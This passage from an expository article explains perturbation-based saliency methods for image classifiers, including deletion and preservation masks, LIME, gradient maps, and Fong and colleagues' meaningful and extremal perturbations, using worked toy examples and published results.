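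Preservation can raise the score. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the kept pixels score 3 + 1 = 4, twice as much as the full image, because the search has also discarded the evidence against the class. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a similar effect with a real network. The network's confidence was 0.6 for a photograph of a washbasin and 0.757 when everything outside a selected part of the photograph was set to zero.

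### Where the two games part

The deletion and preservation games no longer agree when pixels interact. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, both with the value 1, and $\lambda = 0.3$. The first classifier outputs the larger of the two values, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, so either pixel alone is enough for a full score. The second outputs the smaller, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, so a full score requires both. In the table, "selected" means removed in the deletion game and kept in the preservation game. The lowest value in each column marks the optimal selection.

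| Pixels selected | Deletion, max | Preservation, max | Deletion, min | Preservation, min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| One | 1.3 | **−0.7** | **0.3** | 0.3 |
| Both | **0.6** | −0.4 | 0.6 | **−0.4** |

For the maximum, deletion has to remove both pixels, since either one would keep the score at 1, while preservation keeps just one. For the minimum, deletion only has to remove one pixel to bring the score to 0, but preservation has to keep both. Partly fading pixels does not improve on any of these results.

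When the best mask selects only one of two pixels, it could equally well have selected the other. The map shows only the selected pixel, so a reader can't tell from it that the choice was arbitrary.

The per-pixel penalty $\lambda$ also matters more than it did in the linear case. If $\lambda$ rises to 0.6, removing both pixels from the first classifier's image adds a penalty of 1.2 but lowers the score by only 1. The best deletion mask then removes nothing, although the classifier's output depends entirely on those two pixels.

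If sliding occlusion covers one pixel at a time, it fails on the first classifier whatever its other settings. Hiding either pixel alone leaves the score at 1, so both get an importance of zero. Fong and Vedaldi gave this as a reason to optimise a whole mask, which can capture the effect of removing several regions together.

They were less careful in describing masks from the deletion game, calling a Pekinese dog's face and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts". The game shows only that the classifier fails without these parts, not that it would recognise the dog from its face alone. A part can be necessary without being sufficient, as a single pixel is for the second classifier above.

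### Redundant and joint evidence in photographs

Photographs often contain redundant evidence, such as two dogs of the same breed. They can also contain joint evidence, where a classifier responds only to several parts in combination.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a network that detects bleeding in brain CT scans to demonstrate redundancy. It calls a region sufficient if showing only that region roughly preserves the output, and necessary if hiding it brings the output close to what the network gives for an uninformative input. A region that is necessary in this sense can have parts that are dispensable on their own, like the two pixels of the first classifier.

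In every scan illustrated in the paper, the sufficient mask covered one or two haemorrhages but never all, while the necessary mask included at least part of every haemorrhage. In one scan with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only the left side and the necessary mask marked both. A doctor who saw only the sufficient mask might conclude that the network had missed the bleeding on the right. These are selected scans, not a count over the whole data set, but they match what the two-pixel example predicts for redundant evidence.

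The same paper's second example is a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its sufficient masks covered only the smile itself. Hiding that region did not change the prediction, because a generative model consistently filled the gap with another smile, based on the rest of the face. The necessary masks added mainly the dimples and eyes, and when the model redrew all of these regions, half of the new faces were not smiling. The need to hide more than the smile may be due to the generative model as much as to the classifier. Blurring the mouth would not have added a new smile, so it might have lowered the classifier's score without any change to the eyes.

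A test that keeps only one region can also fail to show that the region is enough for the label in general. Kelly and Chockler studied a photograph that a network classified as "ladybug". The network gave the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels when the rest were black, but adding back a few more changed the label to "eft", a young newt. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) therefore treats keeping the label after deletion as a weaker requirement than formal sufficiency, which requires the prediction to hold whatever the other pixels show.

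### Playing both games at once

One can also search for a region that preserves the score when shown and destroys it when hidden. Fong and colleagues credit this hybrid to Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal. It maximises the difference between the two scores:

$$f_c(\Phi(x;m)) - f_c(\Phi(x;1-m))$$

Fong and colleagues fix the area of the mask in advance. If we instead subtract the same penalty of 0.3 per selected pixel, the results for the two-pixel image are easy to compare. For both classifiers, selecting nothing gives a total of −1, selecting one pixel gives −0.3 and selecting both gives 0.4. The hybrid therefore selects both pixels each time. Its mask includes every relevant pixel but doesn't show whether the two could replace each other or only work together. Playing the deletion and preservation games separately does show this, because deletion selects more pixels than preservation when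 the evidence is redundant and fewer when it is joint.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* uses a weighted version of the hybrid and proves bounds on the size of the combined region. Suppose that the sufficient region remains sufficient when more of the image is visible, and that the necessary region remains necessary when more of the image is hidden. Then the two regions must overlap, and some combined region is at least as large as the larger of the two but smaller than the sum of their sizes. If one region contains the other, the larger one is both sufficient and necessary. This was approximately the case in the CT scans, where the combined masks looked almost identical to the necessary ones.

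The ladybug shows that the first assumption can fail for real classifiers. Regions that are both sufficient and necessary can also be very large if they must preserve the original confidence as well as the label. Using their own pixel ranking, Kelly and Chockler needed an average of about 4% of the image to keep the label. They needed about 53% for a region that was sufficient, necessary and restored the original confidence, and a map that large may be accurate but does little to narrow down which pixels matter.

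### LIME's linear fit

LIME answers a different local question from either game, because its linear model summarises many edits instead of singling out one. Let $z_i$ be 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $x_z$ be the resulting image. With a constant term $v_0$, the fit minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi(z)\Big(f_c(x_z) - v_0 - \sum_i v_iz_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

plus a penalty that keeps the rule simple. For the closeness weight $\pi(z)$, Ribeiro and colleagues used $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the edited image and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. *GLIME* (2023), a paper on making LIME more stable, describes an image version that draws every on/off combination with equal probability and penalises the squares of the coefficients.

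If each of the four pixels in the first example is its own superpixel and hidden pixels become zero, the outputs are exactly linear in $z$. Without the penalty, LIME's coefficients are then (3, 0, −2, 1), the same as gradient times input. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found that LIME's coefficients are similar to integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients is a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the photograph and multiplies it by the total change in each pixel. Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that with enough samples the coefficients settle around an explicit limit, so the random sampling matters less and less, though the limit still depends on the chosen superpixels.

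In the two-pixel image, a linear rule's coefficients do not distinguish the maximum from the minimum. If all four combinations of visible and hidden pixels count equally, the fit gives both pixels a coefficient of 0.5 for either classifier. The heatmaps would be identical, although the maximum responds when either pixel is visible and the minimum responds only when both are. The constant term differs (0.25 for the maximum and −0.25 for the minimum), but a heatmap does not show it.

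If $\pi$ instead concentrates on images close to the original, the case with both pixels hidden gets little weight. Both coefficients then approach 0 for the maximum and 1 for the minimum, the same values that removing one pixel at a time would give. The width of the neighbourhood can therefore determine whether redundant evidence appears on the map.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear rule may not be faithful when the classifier is highly non-linear even near the image. They propose estimating the rule's error on the sampled images and showing it to the user. In the equally weighted fit above, the rule is off by 0.25 for every combination, which is a large error for scores between 0 and 1. The user can tell from this error that the pixels interact, but not how, because the error is the same size for both classifiers.

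### What sensitivity can and cannot show

The gradient map still correctly measures sensitivity to small changes, which is useful for judging how fragile a prediction is. This sensitivity matters especially for adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of added noise too faint to see. In the four-pixel image, brightening the black pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. The gradient map predicts this increase, while gradient times input and both games give the pixel no importance.

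Simonyan and colleagues expected sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and had some success using their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Their top-five error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner, they had trained their network only on image labels, without marked object positions. The gradient evidently contains information about where things are. But they used the maps only to start a colour-based segmentation that filled in the rest of the object, so the result is a poor test of whether the maps marked all the evidence the network used.

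Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, argue that sensitivity is the wrong measure for that purpose. A pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information is available elsewhere in the image, and a pixel with a small gradient can still be necessary. They state this as a premise of their preservation method and do not test it separately, but a slight change to the two-pixel image supports it. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.99. The gradient of the maximum is (1, 0), but removing the first pixel would lower the score by only 0.01, to the value of the second. The gradient of the minimum is (0, 1), and removing the first pixel, which has a gradient of zero, would reduce the score to zero.

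The gradient can also be small everywhere because the classifier is confident. Suppose a network classifies images as "dog" or "cat", and the raw score for "dog" is higher by 8. The softmax then gives "dog" a probability of 0.9997, and a small change in the score difference barely affects it. If the dog's head contributes 10 to the difference, removing the head puts the score for "dog" 2 below the score for "cat", and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.12. The linear approximation at the original image predicts a fall of about 0.003, but the actual fall is 0.88. Using raw scores would avoid this error, but a raw score can also be flat around one image and change steeply further away.

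## The 2017 method: blurring the smallest region that removes the class

The gradient at the original photograph poorly predicts the effect of large edits, so Fong and Vedaldi recompute it as the edit grows. Their algorithm changes the mask a little, runs the classifier on the edited image, computes a new gradient and repeats these steps 300 times. In the paper's opening example, it found a blur that lowered the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

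A low score alone does not show that the mask covers what the network relied on. According to Fong and colleagues, an unrestricted search for edits with a large effect usually ends in an artefact. Most of the 2017 method's design consists of restrictions on this search.

### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi show two artefacts they obtained with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of a cup of espresso, the search could use a constant colour, noise and blur together. It produced a mask with elaborate swirls along the rim of the cup, which lowered the network's probability for espresso from 0.9964 to 0.0000. For a photograph of a maypole, the search used only a constant colour. It left the pole intact and put sharp marks in the sky, which lowered the probability for maypole from 0.9568 to 0.0000.

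Both masks are correct as predictions about one exact edit, but anyone who read the second as a saliency map would conclude that the network recognises maypoles by the sky.

GoogLeNet was trained on ordinary photographs, which does little to determine how it responds to pictures that look nothing like them. A gradient-based search can easily produce such pictures. Fong and Vedaldi consider the resulting artefacts informative because they are part of the network's behaviour, but wanted to describe how it behaves under normal conditions.

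### Penalties for size and roughness

The basic deletion game adds a size penalty to the class score. The full objective also penalises rough masks and averages the score over small shifts of the image:

$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);\, M))\big]$$

The search adjusts a coarse mask $m$ of 28 × 28 cells, each covering 8 × 8 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. $M$ is $m$ enlarged to full size and smoothed. Using a coarse mask reduces the number of values to adjust from 50,176 to 784 and makes fine patterns like the swirls much harder to form.

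The middle term is the total variation. $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between cell $u$ and its neighbours to the right and below. The formula raises the size of each difference to the power $\beta$, which is 3 in the standard settings, and adds up the results.

The last term is the class score averaged over shifts of the image by a few pixels, $\tau$, while the mask stays in place. A pattern that lowers the score only when its edges line up with particular pixels loses its effect after such a shift, but blurring a dog's whole face still lowers the score.

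The standard weights are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$. Some invented masks show what they mean in practice:

| Cells removed from the 28 × 28 mask | Size penalty | Roughness penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10 × 10 square with sharp edges | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.410 |
| The same square, with edges that fade out in four steps | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 100 single cells that do not touch | 0.010 | 4.000 | 4.010 |
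| The same 100 cells, each only 10% removed | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| All 784 cells | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.078 |

A mask improves on leaving the image unchanged only if it lowers the score by more than the sum of its penalties. The score is a probability and can fall by at most 1, so the 100 scattered cells can never do this. A solid square can, but its sharp edges give it a larger penalty than blurring the entire photograph. Gradual edges add little because the formula cubes each step. One jump from 0 to 1 adds 1, while four steps of 0.25 add only 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625. The soft outlines of the 2017 masks therefore come partly from the formula and do not show that a region's importance tapers off. *SSplain* (2025), a method for explaining diagnoses of an eye disease in premature babies, also penalises total variation but uses an exponent of 1, so it penalises sharp and gradual edges equally.

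The fourth row shows a drawback of the exponent. Faint speckles add almost nothing to the roughness penalty, so the penalty can't prevent them. Enlarging and smoothing the mask helps because it blends each cell with its neighbours.

The maypole search used the standard two weights and exponent, but it still put marks in the sky. The espresso search used weights ten times smaller. The penalties evidently did not prevent these marks when the replacement was a constant colour. Fong and Vedaldi observe that a constant colour or noise can create sharp colour contrasts more easily than blur can, and they made blur their standard replacement.

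### One run, from blurred disc to finished mask

The search starts with a blurred disc at the centre of the image. To choose its size, the program tries radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 and takes the smallest disc that suppresses the class by at least 99%. If no disc does, it starts from a fully blurred image. Suppression is relative to two reference images:

$$p' = \frac{p - p_b}{p_0 - p_b}$$

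$p$ is the probability for the edited image, $p_0$ for the original and $p_b$ for the fully blurred copy, so $p'$ is 1 for the original and 0 for full blur. The paper's formula has $p_0$ instead of $p_b$ in the numerator, apparently a misprint, since the original image would then get 0. If $p_0$ is 0.90 and $p_b$ is 0.10, a disc has to bring the probability down to 0.108.

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, report that starting the search from this blurred disc worked better than starting from random values or a uniform mask of 0, 0.5 or 1. This is probably because small edits barely change the probability of a confident prediction, so a search that starts from the untouched image gets little guidance. If the disc already hides the object, the size penalty can shrink the blurred region until the score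 begins to rise. The program also softens the disc's edge, because a hard edge could trigger an artefact.

Each of the 300 iterations then goes through the same steps:

1. Enlarge the 28 × 28 mask eightfold and smooth it with a Gaussian 5 pixels wide.
2. Shift the image against the mask by a random whole number of pixels, from 0 to 3.
3. Blur the image through the mask, with a maximum width of 10 pixels, and run GoogLeNet on the result.
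4. Add the two penalties to the class probability and back-propagate the total to the 784 mask values.
5. Update these values with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value, at a learning rate of 0.1. Clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.

The preservation game uses the same procedure, but Fong and Vedaldi thought its masks looked worse. In a difficult image with a low class score, there is always some evidence to delete, but raising the score may be impossible without artefacts.

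### Evidence that the safeguards work

The 2017 paper does not test the safeguards one at a time. Some later measurements by Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, come close. They ran the 2017 method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with masks of different resolutions and computed deletion and insertion scores. With the network VGG19, the averages were:

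| Mask resolution | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.073 | 0.438 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| 14 × 14 | 0.175 | 0.565 |

Finer masks lowered the class score more, but the pixels they marked were worse at restoring it. Artefacts would produce this pattern. Marks in the sky can lower the score for "maypole", but showing the network those patches of sky won't restore it. Artefacts may not explain the whole trend, though. Qi and colleagues note that coarse masks restore larger pieces of the image with more context, which also raises the insertion score.

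Their test of the roughness penalty is cleaner. They removed the penalty from their own variant of the method, which has the same two penalties but a different search. At 224 × 224, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, while the insertion score dropped from 0.525 to 0.371. At 28 × 28, the insertion score dropped only from 0.570 to 0.518, so a coarse mask already has part of the penalty's effect.

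Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, object that enlarging and smoothing a coarse mask rules out a sharp mask even where one would be best. Cells of 8 × 8 pixels can't tightly outline a thin object such as a spider's leg.

### Checking the masks with new edits

A mask describes an edit, so its user can try related edits by hand. GoogLeNet gave "chocolate sauce" a probability of 0.610 for a photograph of a jar of sauce and a spoon, and the mask unexpectedly highlighted the spoon. When Fong and Vedaldi perturbed a box around the jar, the probability fell to 0.351, and when they perturbed one around the spoon, it fell to 0.015. For the truck whose score rose when they perturbed its bumper, perturbing a box based on the mask reduced the probability from 0.717 to 0.018.

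Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's chocolate sauce photographs contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at, but they did not report a count. Others have retold the example less carefully. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), for instance, present it in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* as the detection of a bias in ImageNet. The two boxes show convincingly that the spoon mattered more than the jar in this photograph. Showing that the network generally relies on spoons would require removing them from many such photographs or adding them to pictures of something else.

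The test of simplified masks covers far more images. It used 5,000 photographs, and scores fell quickly with all three replacements. Fong and Vedaldi smoothed each mask and removed the parts of the image where its value was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 0.95. With thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, the removed region tended to cover the part that the original mask had marked. But a higher threshold removes more of the image, so even badly placed masks would eventually bring the score down. A comparison with equally large regions elsewhere in the same photographs would have made the result stronger.

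Another experiment compares the masks with other saliency methods. For each method, Fong and Vedaldi cut the map at several thresholds, drew the tightest box around what remained and blurred the image inside the box. They then looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. On average, their masks gave smaller boxes at all four levels than the gradient map, Grad-CAM, sliding occlusion and three other methods.

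The comparison favours the masks in two ways. The search had optimised them for nearly the same task, using the same kind of blur on the same network. Boxes also penalise scattered maps, since a single stray pixel in a corner can make the tightest box almost as large as the image. The result supports the claim that the masks find small regions with a large effect, but it is weaker evidence about whether the other maps were wrong.

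To compare eyes and feet, Fong and Vedaldi averaged the mask over a 5 × 5 pixel window around each marked eye and foot. A high value means the mask keeps the pixels. The average around the feet was 3.82 times the average around the eyes for tigers, 3.70 times for dogs, 3.03 times for birds, 1.96 times for amphibians and reptiles, and 1.07 times for bison.

The starting disc could explain part of this difference. Feet are often near the bottom of a picture, outside a central disc, so they start out visible, while the head is more likely to be inside the disc. Repeating the measurement from random starting masks would show how much of the pattern comes from the classifier.

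### Why the masks are poor at locating objects

Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their method to score best on tests of how well a saliency map locates an object, and ran them "for completeness". The deletion game is meant to find the smallest part that matters, or a misleading cue such as the spoon, whereas these tests score a map on how well it marks the object that people have labelled.

In the localisation test, a program used saliency maps to draw a box around the main object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A box counted as wrong if its overlap with the annotated box was less than half of the area the two covered together. The pixels to enclose were chosen in one of three ways: those above a set fraction of the map's highest value, those that together held a set fraction of its total, or those above a set multiple of its mean. Fong and Vedaldi tuned each threshold on separate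 images.

| Error rate (%) | Share of highest value | Share of total | Multiple of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, five classes | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Mask, standard settings | 48.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Gradient map | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Sliding occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

Excitation backpropagation, introduced in the same paper as the pointing game, passes a class signal back through the network and weights it by the activity of each layer. It had the lowest error in two of the three columns, and the mask had the lowest in the third.

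For the masks in the first row, Fong and Vedaldi suppressed the five most likely classes at once, increased $\lambda_1$ tenfold and lowered $\beta$ to 2 to cover more of the object. For a dog, the five classes may include several similar breeds, and hiding the evidence for all of them requires masking more of the dog. The standard masks did worse by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The changes improved agreement with human annotations, but the resulting masks no longer explain a single class.

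In the harder pointing game on COCO, with 20,721 validation images, the five-class masks pointed to the right object 37.49% of the time, compared with 27.93% for the centre of the image, 41.10% for Grad-CAM and 44.50% for sliding occlusion. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which subtracts a contrasting signal to make the map more specific to the class, reached 50.95%. On difficult images, where the class covered less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class was present, the masks scored 30.64% and Grad-CAM 30.59%.

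The standard single-class masks scored 36.40% on all images and 28.21% on the difficult ones. The main paper gives the same figures for the gradient map, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.

Fong and Vedaldi also tried occlusion with soft-edged, blurred circles instead of grey squares. This version scored 45.41%, far better than the optimised masks, although both methods remove pixels by blurring them. The blur is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

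They acknowledge that the method often fails to produce a clear mask when the object is very small, and they attribute this to the penalties on size and roughness. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Fully removing one isolated cell adds 0.0001 to the size penalty and 0.04 to the roughness penalty, because the cell differs sharply from its four neighbours. The smoothing then spreads the blur out, leaving the cell only partly blurred. However, the masks marked some very small objects surprisingly well, including some traffic lights.

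Low probabilities are another obstacle, since they leave little to gain from removing anything. If a class starts at 0.003, even suppressing it completely offsets the penalty for removing at most 30 cells. Qi and colleagues found that very small outputs for some COCO labels badly affected the search. They add that methods of this kind usually do not work well when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01. However, Fong and Vedaldi judged that the masks highlighted the glasses in most of a set of 50 photographs of sunglasses, even though GoogLeNet classified only four of them correctly and gave 17 a probability below 0.01.

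### Masks for adversarial images

Fong and Vedaldi created adversarial images by adding faint noise with a standard attack, and computed a mask for the network's top prediction on each. These masks looked different from those for clean images. To measure the difference, they trained a second network, AlexNet, to decide from the mask alone whether an image was clean or adversarial. After training on 4,000 examples, it classified 93.6% of 1,000 others correctly. It did much worse with maps from the other saliency methods.

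They also blurred 5,000 adversarial images, using the mask learned for each one. This suppressed the false label. The label that the network had given the clean image came first again in 40.64% of cases and was always among the top five. The correct label came first in 37.32% of cases.

Blurring any part of an adversarial image may weaken the noise there, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the position of the mask contributed. Applying the same amount of blur in random places would have been a useful control. The detector was also trained on examples of the attack it was tested on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later produced adversarial images whose explanations, including masks of this kind, look ordinary (*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, 2018).

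### Weights without a common unit

The objective adds up a probability, an area and a measure of roughness. With the standard weights, removing 100 more cells is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.01 and the roughness stays the same. Nothing about the classifier or the photograph justifies this particular trade-off. Fong and colleagues later criticized the 2017 method for the same reason, noting that the three terms have no common scale and that different weights produce different masks with no clear way to compare them.

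Fong and Vedaldi chose the weights by hand for GoogLeNet. The same values worked reasonably well for two other networks, whose masks mostly marked similar parts of the image, though the results for GoogLeNet looked slightly better. Masks of other sizes needed different weights. When Fong and Vedaldi masked the internal layers of AlexNet, they used $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ for a 27 × 27 grid and $10^{-2}$ for a 6 × 6 grid. The penalty is summed over cells, so a grid with fewer cells needs a larger weight.

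The other settings matter as well. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied them on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. A larger blur radius made the masks for an ordinary ResNet noisier and sparser. Changing the number of iterations also changed the masks, and had by far the largest effect on their average insertion scores, 74 times that of the random seed, compared with 16.6 times for the blur radius. The figure for iterations exaggerates the difference between sensible choices, because the range tested included stopping after only 10. The seed may also matter more than its small effect on the averages suggests, since two different masks can have the same score.

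The seed affects the result in that test only because Bansal and colleagues replaced the starting disc with random masks. They argue that the disc strongly biases the search towards a certain type of explanation. Starting from the disc makes the result more repeatable, but a repeatable mask can still reflect where the search began.

### A search that can stop too early

The starting point matters because the objective is not convex. It can have many local minima, which are masks that no small change improves even though a very different mask would be better, and gradient descent may stop at any of them. Qi and colleagues show two cases with 224 × 224 masks. The mask ended up on a person in a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, and on the grass in a photograph of an impala.

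They also showed that better masks exist. On VGG19, with 28 × 28 masks and the same penalties, the 2017 search ended with an average objective of 0.335, while theirs reached 0.224. Their search, which uses integrated gradients to choose its direction, also reached a lower value at both other pairs of weights they tried. A 2017 mask is therefore the best that one search found, so calling its region the "smallest" that removes the class overstates the result.

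The safeguards against artefacts are also incomplete. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) note that searching over a mask's individual values can still satisfy the objective without producing a meaningful explanation. They add that smoothing a coarse mask lowers this risk but also reduces fidelity.

Each run returns a single mask for one image and one set of weights. On the graphics card that Qi and colleagues used, a run of up to 500 iterations took about 15 seconds. The mask does not show how far the score would fall if the blurred region were half as large. A user can repeat the search with a higher $\lambda_1$ to get a smaller region. However, the new search may stop at a different local minimum, so the smaller region may not lie inside the larger one.

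## Extremal perturbations: the best mask of a fixed area

With the 2017 method, the user learns a mask's area only after the search. With Fong and colleagues' 2019 method, the user chooses the area first, and the search looks for the mask of that area with the highest class score. All the candidates have the same area, so the user doesn't have to decide how to weigh area against score.

Fong and colleagues mostly play the preservation game with raw scores. For an image with $|\Omega|$ pixels and an area $a$ between 0 and 1, the best mask is

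$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The family $\mathcal{M}$ contains only masks that change gradually from pixel to pixel. The 2017 objective penalized rough masks but did not exclude them.

To choose the area, the user sets a target score $f_0$, runs the search at several areas and takes the smallest one that reaches the target:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x;m_a)) \ge f_0\}$$

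Fong and colleagues call the mask $m_{a^*}$ an extremal perturbation. Their target was the score of the unedited image, and they tried areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Suppose the unedited image scores 20, and the best masks have these invented scores:

| Area kept | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best raw score | 12 | 18 | 22 | 24 |

The extremal mask is then the one that keeps 20% of the image.

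### What an extremal mask implies about smaller masks

A 2017 mask comes with a prediction about one edit. An extremal mask also comes with a prediction about every smaller mask in the family, namely that none of them reaches the target. To see why, take any mask $m'$ in $\mathcal{M}$ whose area $a'$ is below $a^*$. Then

$$f_c(\Phi(x;m')) \le f_c(\Phi(x;m_{a'})) < f_0$$

The first inequality holds because $m_{a'}$ has the highest score of all masks with area $a'$. The second holds because $a^*$ is the smallest area that reaches the target. Neither step requires scores to rise with area. Other masks of area $a^*$ may work equally well, and some larger masks may fail.

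This is a bold prediction, and a single smaller mask that reaches the target would refute it. Confirming it would require ruling out every smaller mask, which the search can't do, for two reasons.

One is that it tries only a few areas. In the invented example it has covered masks of exactly 5% and 10%, so a 12% mask might reach the target too. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi show 58 masks, of which 20 have an area of 5% or 10%, 27 have an area of 20%, and 11 have an area of 40% or more. Where the listed area is 20%, the true minimum could be only slightly above 10%.

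The other reason is that gradient descent may miss the best mask of a given area. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, note that the method computes the mask for each area from scratch, so it can settle on different regions from one run to the next. They instead trained a small network for each image that takes a pixel's position and the desired area as inputs and outputs the mask value. Their masks grew more smoothly as the area increased. But when they started training from different random weights, they got plausible masks for some images that did not overlap at all. A failed search at 10% is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that no 10% mask works.

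### Sorting the mask to fix its area

Gradient descent needs mask values between 0 and 1, which makes area harder to define. In a ten-pixel mask with $a = 0.3$, three values of 1 and seven of 0 add up to 3, but so do ten values of 0.3, which partly blur every pixel. Counting the values close to 1 would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose a threshold.

Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target vector $r_a$, which has zeros for the share of pixels to remove followed by ones for the share to keep:

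$$R_a(m) = \|\operatorname{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2$$

Take the ten-pixel mask (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.1, 0):

| Sorted mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The area loss is 0.27. For the mask with ten values of 0.3 it is 2.10, and for a mask that keeps four pixels fully it is 1. Any mask that keeps exactly three pixels has a loss of zero, wherever those pixels are.

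Sorting only rearranges the values, so back-propagation can return each difference to the pixel it came from. In the example, this pushes the seventh pixel up from 0.6 towards 1 and the fifth down from 0.2 towards 0. The loss always pushes up the pixels that currently rank highest, which may make it hard to replace pixels selected early in the search.

The search maximises the class score minus $\lambda R_a(m)$, so the objective again includes a weight. Fong and colleagues argue that this does not bring back the old trade-off, because they make $\lambda$ as large as the computation can handle. The mask then has nearly the right area, and the exact weight hardly matters. Sarpong and Commey likewise credit the hard area constraint with avoiding sensitivity to $\lambda$. A small mismatch always remains, because the soft edges of a smooth mask contain values between 0 and 1. Longer edges contain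 more of these values, so the area loss also favours compact regions, which Fong and colleagues regard as an advantage.

### Smooth masks that still reach 1

The search adjusts a coarse grid $\bar m$ and turns it into a smooth, full-size mask. Smoothing usually averages neighbouring values with a kernel, a set of weights that depend on distance, and this lowers the peaks. For example, weights of ½, 1 and ½, divided by their sum, turn the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). The cell that was supposed to stay sharp is now half removed, which conflicts with an area loss that pushes values towards 0 or 1.

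Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average:

$$m(u) = \max_v\ k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

With the same weights, the row becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), and the peak stays at 1. In general, if the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1 and $k(0) = 1$, then $m(u)$ is never below $\bar m(u)$, so a cell with value 1 keeps that value.

Fong and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the mask can change. Suppose the kernel is Lipschitz with constant $K$, which means that its value changes by at most $K$ per pixel of distance. Let $m(u)$ be the larger of two mask values $m(u)$ and $m(u')$, and let $v$ be the cell that produced it. The same cell is also a candidate at $u'$, so

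$$m(u) - m(u') \le \bar m(v)\,\big[k(u-v) - k(u'-v)\big] \le K\|u-u'\|$$

If $K$ is 0.05, the mask needs at least 20 pixels to rise from 0 to 1. This rules out sharp speckles, as well as tiny holes in a region that the mask keeps. Ordinary smoothing has a similar limit, so the advantage of max-convolution is that it preserves the peaks.

One practical problem is that a maximum passes its gradient back only to the winning cell. Fong and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth maximum, a weighted average that favours large values:

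$$\operatorname{smax}_{T} f = \frac{\sum_v f(v)\exp(f(v)/T)}{\sum_v \exp(f(v)/T)}$$

For the values 1, 0.5 and 0, the result is 0.66 at $T = 1$ and practically 1 at $T = 1/20$, the paper's setting. A very large $T$ would give the plain average, 0.5. The proof above covers the true maximum, so the limit holds only approximately for the masks the search produces.

The kernel itself has a misprint, which appears in both the preprint and the conference version by Fong and colleagues. With $z$ as the distance from a cell in units of the kernel's width, the printed formula is

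$$k(z) = \exp\big(\max\{0,\, z-1\}^2/4\big)$$

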